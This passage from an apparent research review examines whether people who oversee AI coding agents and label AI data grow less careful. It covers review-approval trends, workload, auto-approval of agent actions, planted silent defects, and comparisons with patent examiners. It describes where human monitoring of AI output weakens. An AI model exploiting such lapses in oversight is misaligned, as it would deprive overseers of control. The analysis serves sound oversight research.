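When her reputation is low, the monitor stops investing because she believes she is probably not good at the work and has little skill left to preserve. If she stops while the firm manipulates, her expected future rewards are worth about 1.54*p*. Investment protects them from a 20 per cent yearly risk of loss, so it is worth about 0.31*p* a year. Once *p* falls below 0.16, that is less than the 0.05 it costs.

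When her reputation is high, she stops investing in her skill for a different reason. The firm behaves because it expects her to catch any misconduct. If she kept her skill up, the firm would go on behaving and her reputation would stay the same, so she would pay 0.05 a year for no reward. She therefore lets her skill decay until the firm is tempted to misbehave. To outsiders, these look like her best years, because her reputation is high and the firm is behaving.

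She invests only in between, where the firm manipulates and she has a fair chance of catching it. With these numbers, the upper limit of this range can lie anywhere from 0.29 to 0.74, depending on what she and the firm expect of each other. Her investment encourages manipulation because a firm that sees her keeping up her skill has less reason to wait. If it saw her neglecting her skill, it would do well to wait until she had lost more of it.

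A firm that thought only about the present would manipulate when *p* was below 0.2, since the expected yearly penalty is 5*p* and the gain is 1. It starts earlier because manipulating also tests whether she is weak. Each month that the firm gets away with it, both sides think it more likely that she is, which leads her to give up sooner.

Suppose the monitor starts at 0.9 and the upper limit is 0.74. For about a year the firm behaves and she neglects her skill. Then the firm starts manipulating and she starts investing in her skill. If she has caught nothing after another 2.7 years, she stops investing for good. About 69 per cent of monitors who enter this second phase catch the firm before they give up, so the long decline into uselessness happens to those who were already bad and a few who were unlucky.

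### Why term limits help in this model

The firm gains from manipulation partly because it brings the monitor closer to giving up. A rule that replaces her before she does so removes this gain, because the firm must start again with a newcomer with a good reputation. Marinovic and Szydlowski show that such a limit lowers the upper end of the manipulation range in the equilibrium with the most manipulation. In the example, that monitor would give up after about 3.7 years, so a three-year term would end before then. They also find that if replacement would leave a monitor worse off, the prospect makes her invest at reputations where she would otherwise stop.

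The argument leaves out the main drawback of replacing people, which is the time a newcomer needs to learn the job. In the argument, a new monitor is as likely to be good as the old one was at the start, but a real auditor may need a year or two to understand a client. Evidence on whether rotation helps in practice comes from financial auditing, which a later section covers.

How the monitor is paid matters just as much. In the basic model, she is paid only for detections. When Marinovic and Szydlowski add a wage that rises with reputation, the neglect at high reputation can disappear. Under their assumptions, at a reputation of 0.8 in the example, a yearly wage that rises by 0.0003 for each percentage point of reputation would be enough, which is less than 1 per cent of the yearly cost of investing. A well-regarded audit firm whose fees depend on its reputation should therefore have a reason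 to maintain its skills even when its clients are honest. A bounty hunter for software flaws, who earns nothing between finds, is closer to the basic model.

It also helps if missed manipulation comes to light in other ways. With *p* at 0.5 and constant manipulation, the reputation of a monitor who invests falls by 0.25 a year. If scandals exposed a bad monitor's misses at a rate of 0.8 a year, the absence of a scandal would count partly in her favour, and the decline would slow to 0.05 a year. She would then take longer to give up.

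Marinovic and Szydlowski also consider bribes. A monitor who doubts that she will get another chance to catch the firm wants more money for looking away, but a firm that expects to get away with misconduct for years can also pay more. If the reward for detection is large enough, no monitor accepts a bribe, and if it is too small, every monitor does. In between, only long-serving monitors with low reputations accept.

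One monitor can sensibly watch several firms if she can tell which of them did wrong. Each firm then prefers to let the others take the risk of testing her, so all of them manipulate less. If she can only punish the whole group, the firms manipulate more, because the others bear most of the penalty for what any one firm does.

### Vague missions

Unlike this monitor, who knows what she is looking for, some officials have a vague mission. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, who applied the theory of career concerns to government agencies in 1999, argued that this weakens the incentive to work. If outsiders don't know which of several goals an official was pursuing, the result on any one goal is weaker evidence of the official's talent.

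One can represent uncertainty about the mission as extra noise in the two-period version of Holmström's model, where effort is one half if ability and noise have equal variances. If this uncertainty adds noise of the same variance, effort falls to one third. Employers can later check an evaluator's finding on whether a model can help someone make a particular toxin. But an evaluator who must establish that a model is "safe and beneficial" can always say that a fault found later wasn't what she was looking for, and employers may have to agree.

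### When the second opinion comes from an AI

Many evaluators now work with an AI tool that gives its own verdict. Overruling the tool, like overruling a colleague, affects how able the evaluator looks. *Attribution and Persuasion*, by Li, Li and colleagues, models a decision-maker choosing between her own first opinion and an AI's recommendation. The two can differ because the AI used information she overlooked (attention) or because they weighed the same information differently (comprehension). Deferring to the AI on comprehension means admitting that it has better judgement, whereas deferring on attention only means admitting that she missed a detail.

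An AI in this model is "interpretable" if the decision-maker sees what information it picked up and what it treated as important. Otherwise she sees only its recommendation. Seeing the reasons can make her less willing to listen to the AI.

Suppose a programmer reviews code changes, 40 per cent of which are faulty. A warning sign can appear in two places. In one it appears exactly when the change is faulty, and in the other it appears by chance 20 per cent of the time. The reviewer spots a sign 70 per cent of the time and correctly judges which place matters 90 per cent of the time. The AI spots a sign 90 per cent of the time but correctly judges which place matters only 75 per cent of the time. For one change, the reviewer sees a sign only in the place she thinks is irrelevant, puts the chance of a fault at 34 per cent and decides to approve, but the AI recommends rejection.

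If the AI shows that it also found a sign in the other place, the change must be faulty, and she rejects it. If it shows that it saw the same things she did but considers the other place decisive, the chance of a fault rises only to 48 per cent, and she still approves the change. If it shows no reasons, she has to allow for both possibilities, which puts the chance of a fault at 64 per cent, and she rejects the change. Li and colleagues call this an averaging effect. It is stronger for people who often overlook things, because they have more reason to think the AI caught something they missed.

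Li and colleagues show that hiding an AI's reasons can make decisions more accurate when reviewers have career concerns. It could never help a reviewer who wanted only to be right and whose evidence was already fixed, since reasons are information. People with good comprehension often have grounds to overrule an interpretable AI. Those with poor comprehension want to look like them, so they overrule it too, even when it is right. When the AI gives no reasons, the better reviewers defer to it more often, so the weaker ones can defer without looking weak. Li and colleagues also examine the benefits of letting people consult the AI in private, so that nobody knows who deferred.

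They also find a possible effect on effort. A reviewer who can inspect the AI's reasons may accept them without looking at the code again, while one who sees only its verdict gains more from checking for herself and may investigate more.

These theoretical results assume a reviewer who knows exactly how good she and the AI are. Real reviewers don't know this, and those who can't see an AI's reasons will also find it harder to notice that it has started to go wrong. The model is more convincing as a warning that evaluators sometimes overrule an AI to make their own judgement look worth paying for, so frequent disagreement may not be a sign of care.

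### Careful, conformist or passive

Reputation makes an evaluator more careful when the truth comes out soon enough to affect her career, when people can compare it with her verdict, and when they are still unsure of her ability. These conditions largely hold for young securities analysts, since a company's earnings reveal their mistakes within months. They also hold for a while for a rater whose platform includes unmarked questions with known answers. Even then, reputation encourages care only if the evaluator's employer wants accurate verdicts and she can't do as well by guessing what others will say.

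The pull towards conformity is strongest for a judge with a modest reputation who publishes after others have, such as a new testing group that examines a model a month after a famous group has passed it. If each group had to submit its verdict before seeing the other's, the second tester in the earlier example would start from 55 per cent instead of 74 and would report the danger he found. A platform that scores raters by how often they agree with the majority creates the same pull even when no famous group has gone first, because a rater does best by predicting the common answer. A strong reputation reduces the pull, so a long career may improve an evaluator's verdicts in this respect, though it also creates a risk that she will defend opinions she has already published.

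A judge can become passive even without an audience or a predecessor. This happens when she is rewarded only for finding something and comes to believe that she won't. She may believe this because her reputation keeps the client honest, or because years without finding anything have convinced her that she can't see what is there. In the first case, a retainer that depends on her reputation can keep her skills current. In the second, someone has to give her work containing faults she can find, or replace her.

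## Do people who check AI output or label its data grow less careful with experience?

Most of the direct evidence on AI evaluators comes from software, because the sites where programmers share code keep a dated record of every review. This evidence covers months of work and usually shows what reviewers did, but not which faults they missed. Accuracy was also recorded for people who labelled pictures for machine learning a decade ago, and it hardly changed over time.

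### More approvals, fewer comments

Yu and colleagues studied 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Together, the programmers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, ask for a revision, or leave comments without giving a verdict. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period and found that the share ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Giving every reviewer equal weight produces a similar rise, from 30.5 to 36.6 per cent. About 52 per cent of the reviewers approved more often in the late period, 28 per cent approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

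The same paper also reports a rise of 14.5 percentage points, but this larger figure describes the same trend. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time and compared the first tenth, with 27.9 per cent approved, with the last, with 42.4 per cent. In a steady climb, the two ends always differ by more than the averages of the lower and upper halves. Here the first five tenths average 29.3 per cent and the last five 36.7 per cent. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much a typical reviewer's work changed.

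Requests for revision fell from 11.2 per cent in the first tenth to 5.6 per cent in the last. (Yu and colleagues give the same two figures for the early and late periods, probably by mistake, since the tenths average 8.9 per cent in the first half and 6.7 per cent in the second.) The fall in these requests accounts for less than half of the extra approvals. The rest replaced reviews that gave comments but no verdict, which dropped from about 61 to 52 per cent of the total. So part of the change is that reviewers became more willing to give a verdict, perhaps because they knew the agents better.

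Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments (notes on particular lines of code) fell 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and they contained fewer words. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate was stable wrote about as many as before.

### Habituation, calibration or a longer queue

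Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or repetition may have dulled their attention. They favour the third explanation, arguing that a reviewer who merely trusted an agent more would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely.

This argument is weak because trust calibration also predicts lighter inspection. Comments also don't measure inspection very well. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would have found less to comment on and approved more often, so the two changes would have occurred together, as Yu and colleagues observed.

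Code written by people offers a useful comparison. If reviewers had simply become lenient, they should have approved more human work too. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8 per cent of the time when a person had written the code and 30.7 per cent when an agent had. By June the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agents. (It fell further in July, but only 207 reviews stand behind that month's figure.)

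General leniency can't explain this, and neither can tiredness, unless tired reviewers grow stricter with their colleagues. But the comparison can't show whether reviewers got used to agents' code or the code itself improved. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. Programmers may also have begun to give agents the easy changes and keep the hard ones, which would raise approval for agents and lower it for people even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. Yu and colleagues compared monthly averages for a group because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to be followed individually.

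Yu and colleagues also tried other ways to rule out improvement in the agents' work. The typical pull request stayed the same size, though a change of 60 lines can be trivial or dangerous. Among reviewers who handled several agents' work, approval rose by nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent, but the same pattern would appear if all three agents had improved. A separate model for each of 343 reviewers found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. However, each person's review count rises almost in step with the date, and half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so there is little data to separate the two effects.

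Some evidence suggests that workload is a factor. The median wait between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's early period to 13.5 hours in the late one. Most of that wait is presumably queueing, since it is counted from when the agent submits the code, not from when the reviewer opens it. Yu and colleagues conclude that queueing time rose and reading time fell, but they did not measure reading time. The correlation between longer waits and approval was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance, whereas slow reviews should end in approval more often than quick ones if backlog were wearing reviewers down into approving.

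Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research on automation to argue that routine decisions lead people to judge quickly and automatically, and that people then find it hard to switch to slow reasoning in the middle of a task. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Yu's reviewers became habituated, but their records would look much the same if the agents had just improved. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the code's faults at the start and end of the seven months.

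### A fixed amount of attention

Workload is easier to study inside a company, where the number of reviewers is known. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then the firm labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

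The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

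The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month both before and after the change, while the number of silent approvals doubled. The firm's totals fit this, since it had about 1.7 times as many commented reviews from 1.5 times as many reviewers. Pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier number, and the share that got a comment had fallen from 39 to 21 per cent. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful reviewing, which the firm spread over far more code, so these figures don't necessarily show a collapse in care.

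The average pull request received less effort from reviewers, and if the code needed as much checking as before, diligence fell too. But this could have happened without any reviewer becoming lazier, more trusting or less concerned about reputation. The firm also deliberately caused some of the decline when it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. And a reviewer who approved without comment may have read everything and found nothing wrong.

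The firm's reviewers didn't give AI-written code lighter reviews than other code. When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to finish after the first human review. So reviewers' attention fell for all code, whether or not AI wrote it. In the data that Yu and colleagues used, agents submitted their own code, and reviewers may also treat an agent differently from a colleague who submits AI-written code.

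*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares review rates in 332 active code repositories outside this firm. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author looked at it within eight weeks. AI pull requests were 3 to 12 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, but there was no consistent gap when the figures were weighted by contributor. This could happen if a few people submit large amounts of AI-written code that gets little review.

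The share of pull requests that the firm merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, and He and colleagues found that AI-labelled ones were merged about as often as others. These merge rates don't show that quality held up, because a more lenient review lets more through. Reverts are more informative, since programmers revert changes they regret merging. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. Programmers who submitted AI-written changes also opened no more bug fixes in the following two weeks than one would expect from how busy they were.

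He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence against a slow one. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people have fewer chances to notice when they read less of the code. Some faults cause trouble only months later, when a programmer tries to build on the code. The rising volume of pull requests also makes an increase in reverts harder to see in the percentages. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level as developers used more AI, but the revert share stayed low because total pull requests rose by more.

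### Letting the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, change the way they supervise it as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

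Over the same range, users interrupted the agent more often. Those with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, but may not oversee it less.

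That explanation is plausible, but the company gives reasons to be cautious about it. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruption no matter who supervises them. Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can run the code to see whether it works.

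However, the curves don't necessarily show that individuals changed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. They probably differed from the average newcomer from the start, and people who distrusted the agent could have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

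Neither figure measures missed errors, so a user could interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of them. Suppose that a beginner's agent goes wrong in 6 turns out of 100 and the beginner interrupts 5 of them. Two months later, on harder work, it goes wrong in 18 turns out of 100 and the same person interrupts 9. The user used to miss one error in six and now misses half. Real interruptions are even harder to interpret, because many have nothing to do with errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Others stopped it because they had all the help they needed.

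A user who switches from step-by-step to automatic approval gives up little protection if they were only clicking through the requests, but a lot if they were reading them and some of the actions, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo.

Another set of figures from Anthropic covers both supervision and results. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff seem to have sensibly intervened less as the agent improved. But Claude judged whether Claude had succeeded, and an error that both the user and the agent overlooked would count as a success.

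Anthropic sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. It concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and it recommends that governments not require people to approve every action. Such a requirement would make its agent slower and less attractive. The recommendation may well be right, given how little attention people pay to requests they approve all day. But outsiders can't check the data, and Anthropic published no measure of what users failed to catch.

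### Faults that nobody points out

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults so that they could count the ones people missed. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they checked less when a task mattered little, when time was short, or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some checked less on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards that they had done so, for instance when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

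Then 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's first version was correct. In two, it was wrong and failed the automatic checks that every participant had to pass before moving on. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code should have added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

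Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there is a result. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory checks, so almost everyone was diligent if judged by activity alone. But they often chose checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

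Participants were also usually confident after missing a silent defect, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference must be the time the repair took.

Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably better or worse at finding defects than people who rarely did. This is mild evidence against the idea that months of using agents make people careless, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group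 of 36.

Participants improved during the session. Dissanayake and colleagues split the six tasks into two rounds, each with one silent defect, and before the second round they told participants how their first-round solutions had done.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 92% | 91% |
| tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
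| produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often as before, but they chose better things to check and understood the results better. Learning about earlier failures probably helped. One participant who had failed a task that seemed fine said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Few reviewers at work find out so quickly what they missed. Four of the agent's six first versions were also wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a tool, and frequent faults give people a reason to keep checking.

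Participants also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One correct task is poor evidence that an agent that has just failed can now be trusted, so this pattern, if it is real, looks more like a lapse than calibration. But the 11 cases came from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

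Passing tests may mislead professionals in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who relies on that rule can go months without seeing it fail and come to trust it.

### Image labellers who stayed accurate

Researchers worried that repetition would make people who label data do worse work long before coding agents existed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one job, workers wrote more than five million descriptions of parts of pictures over nine months. In two other jobs, each lasting three months, workers wrote questions and answers about pictures and judged whether other workers' questions and answers were correct. Each batch of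 work took three or four minutes. The study focused on people who had done at least 100 batches of a job and compared their accuracy at the start and end of their time on it.

| Job | Workers with 100 or more batches | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

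The third job is the closest to evaluation, and accuracy there rose slightly. Individual checkers' accuracy moved up or down by about three points on average. Three people judged each item, and a checker counted as accurate when she agreed with the majority. This measure could miss a decline in care that all the checkers shared, but when Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, the new majority gave the same verdict on 99.3 per cent of them.

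The time checkers spent on each item also fell by about a quarter, from about 4.5 seconds at the start to less than 3.4 by the end. If time is a fair measure of effort, their effort fell while the quality of their judgements held steady, as with the imaginary evaluator in the first section, whose skill grew while she read less. It is impossible to tell from these data whether checkers would have become more accurate if they had kept to their old pace.

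Variety held up slightly less well than accuracy, even though the instructions required five to ten different descriptions of each picture and at least four types of question. In the picture descriptions, the share of word pairs that workers hadn't just used fell from 82 to 78 per cent, and in the questions it fell from 61 to 54 per cent. About 7 per cent of the people who wrote descriptions and 2 per cent of those who wrote questions ended up submitting stock sentences that were true of almost any picture.

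Steady accuracy might just mean that people did the minimum needed to get paid and that the minimum never changed. Hata and colleagues tested this by hiring 1,134 people to judge, in batches of 58, whether short descriptions matched pictures. Each batch included three hidden questions with known answers. One group had to get 96 per cent of the last 30 hidden questions right and the other only 70 per cent. Some workers could see their score and the threshold, while others learned only whether their work had been accepted.

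The threshold made no significant difference to accuracy. Workers who needed 70 per cent averaged between 93 and 94, and those who needed 96 averaged between 94 and 95. The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced the high threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once it dropped below 96 per cent. A manager who raised the threshold could therefore see average accuracy rise because less accurate workers had left, and mistake this for greater effort among those who remained.

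This result is strong for the kind of work it covers, but the hidden questions were very easy. In one, people had to say whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Somebody who clicked at random would fail such questions, but somebody who had only stopped thinking about the difficult cases would still pass. A threshold of 70 per cent is also unlikely to make anyone relax if ordinary attention already gives 94 per cent.

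Hata's results are also a rough test of Holmström's model. A worker's first five batches were enough to predict accuracy at the end of the job to within 3.4 percentage points on average. An employer therefore had little left to learn about a worker after 20 minutes, and with fixed ability the career incentive should have vanished almost at once. Yet accuracy didn't fall, probably for two reasons. Workers had a more immediate incentive, since they weren't paid for rejected work, and rejections lowered the approval rating they needed to get tasks (95 per cent for these ones). They also had little to gain from slacking, because someone who looks at a picture of a zebra for three seconds will almost certainly notice the stripes.

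Rating a chatbot's answers leaves much more room to cut corners than the labellers' task did, and often nobody has a correct answer to compare with the rater's. Thousands of repetitions didn't ruin the labellers' accuracy, but their task was short and easy, and someone checked the results. It would be unwise to assume that people stay as accurate when they make long, difficult judgements that nobody checks.

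### Months of exposure

Of the three measures of time, these studies mainly cover exposure. Yu and colleagues counted each person's reviews over at most 178 days, Anthropic counted sessions over about five months, and Hata and colleagues counted batches over at most nine months. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues took a single sitting. He and colleagues had 28 months of data and also compared each developer's reviewing before and after they began using AI tools. Silent approvals rose faster than commented reviews in that comparison too, but it tracks the time since a person took up AI, not the number of AI-written changes they had reviewed. These studies mostly can't separate relationship tenure from exposure, because a person's 750th session with Claude Code is also their 750th with Anthropic's product.

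Career stage doesn't explain any of the results. Yu and colleagues compared people with themselves a few months earlier, when they were about as far from retirement. Dissanayake's participants were aged 19 to 35. If approval rises over seven months, it is very unlikely to be because the reviewer has too few working years left to care about reputation. Reputation could still matter over such a short time if employers quickly formed opinions of new reviewers, but none of these studies recorded what employers believed.

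## What do the records of patent examiners and journal reviewers show?

The studies of people who check AI output cover months, but the records of patent examiners and of scientists who review journal articles cover years. Both groups judge many similar cases without an answer key, and the patent office or journal knows who judged each one. The US Patent and Trademark Office employs its examiners and sets how many hours a case should take, while journal reviewers are mostly unpaid and decide for themselves how long to spend.

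### Experienced examiners search less and grant more

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. The examiner searches for *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications that may show somebody already had the idea, and then grants the patent or writes a rejection. The applicant can answer a rejection by narrowing the claims.

In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat took almost 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and followed them until June 2008. They compared the work of 2,797 examiners, allowing for differences between technical fields.

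| Examiner's experience | Earlier patents cited by the examiner | Applications granted | Grants that followed no rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 6.6 | 66.3% | 10.5% |
| 2–4 years | 6.2 | 72.0% | 16.5% |
| 5–7 years | 5.6 | 77.3% | 21.6% |
| 8 years or more | 4.8 | 77.5% | 23.8% |

Lemley and Sampat conclude that senior examiners probably do less work. Senior examiners might cite fewer patents because they find the right ones sooner, but Lemley and Sampat doubt that better searching would also lead them to grant more applications. They also considered whether senior examiners are quicker at negotiating an application down to the part that deserves a patent. The last column is evidence against this, because an examiner who grants an application without first rejecting it hasn't negotiated it down.

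The comparison would be misleading if supervisors gave veterans the better applications. Lemley and Sampat asked about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors whether this happened. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and a minority gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner was free. Veterans' and newcomers' applications were also about the same length and came from applicants with similar numbers of earlier patents.

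As a further check, Lemley and Sampat looked at 2,731 applications that had also gone to the European Patent Office. Among those that Europe granted, new American examiners and those with eight or more years of experience were about equally likely to grant. Among those that Europe rejected, the newcomers granted 54 per cent, and the veterans granted about 12 percentage points more. So the veterans' extra grants seem to have gone mostly to doubtful applications. But the European office makes mistakes too, and the difference in the veteran-newcomer gap between the two groups of applications is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

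Another possibility is that the most careful examiners had left for better jobs. A fifth of the examiners in the sample left by the end of 2006, but they had granted patents about as often as those who stayed. They were also more likely to grant a patent without first rejecting the application, the opposite of what we would expect if the most careful examiners were leaving. However, Lemley and Sampat had data on applications from a single month, so they could compare veterans with newcomers but couldn't track how individual examiners changed over time.

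### Half the hours for the same application

The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they move up the pay grades. An examiner at grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale gets 45.1 hours to examine an artificial intelligence application, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4. Experienced examiners might search less because they have less time. Lemley and Sampat recognised this possibility but had no data on promotions.

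Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, obtained examiners' grades through freedom of information requests and matched them to 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with the same examiner at earlier grades.

| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | The same, allowing for years of experience |
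|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Promoted examiners also searched less. By GS-14, the share of a patent's cited prior art that the examiner, not the applicant, supplied had fallen by 4 percentage points, against an average of about 55 per cent across all grades. Rejections for obviousness also became a smaller share of all rejections. These take the most time, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents and argue that anyone skilled in the field would have done the same. Both changes are small given that the hours were halved, perhaps because examiners had become faster or because the measures are crude.

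The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as one at pay grade GS-7. They quote a junior examiner from a 2010 report for the office, who described working under the quota as "essentially fighting for my life".

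### What experience does when the hours stay the same

Examiners are usually promoted as they gain experience, but not at a fixed rate. Some reach the next grade sooner than others, and over a fifth of those who reach GS-14 stay there for at least eight years. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore check whether the grant rate jumped at promotion, and then how it changed while the grade, and so the hours allowed per application, stayed the same.

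The researchers also had to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, since the two rise together for any one examiner. They grouped experience into two-year bands so that it wouldn't rise exactly in step with the date.

After controlling for grade, an examiner's grant rate rose by about 8 percentage points in the first few years and stayed at that level until about the fifth year. It then fell steadily, returning to its starting level after 14 years. At each of the higher grades, the rate jumped at promotion and eventually declined. For examiners in their ninth year or later at GS-14, it was about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Obviousness rejections also tended to become more common again the longer an examiner stayed at a grade.

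Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until a promotion cuts the time they have to do so. This is nearly the opposite of what the comparison of veterans with newcomers seemed to show. It is also hard to reconcile with fading career incentives. Few examiners rise above GS-14, so those who reach it have little left to gain from impressing their superiors. Under Holmström's model they should ease off, but they became stricter. However, the grant rate isn't a direct measure of effort, and the results for the grades below GS-14 come from examiners who were slow to win promotion.

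### Hours or supervision?

The last two promotions in the table also free an examiner from some or all review by a superior. When Frakes and Wasserman allow for experience, these two promotions add 5.8 of the 10.8 points, though they cut the hours by only 15 per cent. The four earlier promotions add 5 points and cut the hours by 39 per cent. This suggests that lighter supervision matters as well as the cut in hours. But without the adjustment for experience, each of the six promotions adds about the same number of points, so it isn't possible to tell from these data how much of the effect comes from supervision and how much from hours.

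Frakes and Wasserman argue that time is the better explanation. Obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, and they see no clear reason why an examiner who was slacking would cut back on those most. But obviousness rejections take the most work, so an examiner who wanted to save effort would surely start with them. Their stronger argument is that if supervision explained the pattern, superiors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again, which seems unlikely.

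Frakes and Wasserman also tried to show that the extra patents were poor ones. Owners were 42 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after eight years if the examiner had reached GS-14 than if the same examiner had still been at GS-7. The extra grants cannot explain all of this fall. By Frakes and Wasserman's figures, they make up only about a quarter of the patents that GS-14 examiners issue, so even if owners had renewed none of them, the renewal rate would have fallen by about 26 points at most. Owners may also let a valid patent lapse because it isn't worth the renewal fee.

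### When the time budget looks like carelessness

The patent records show that an examiner who uses all her allotted time at both GS-7 and GS-14 will search less and approve more at GS-14, because she has less time for each application. A manager who looks only at her output might easily conclude that she has lost motivation. Her diligence has fallen if the applications need as much work as before, but the cause is the schedule. Urging her to take more care, or replacing her with someone on the same schedule, would achieve little.

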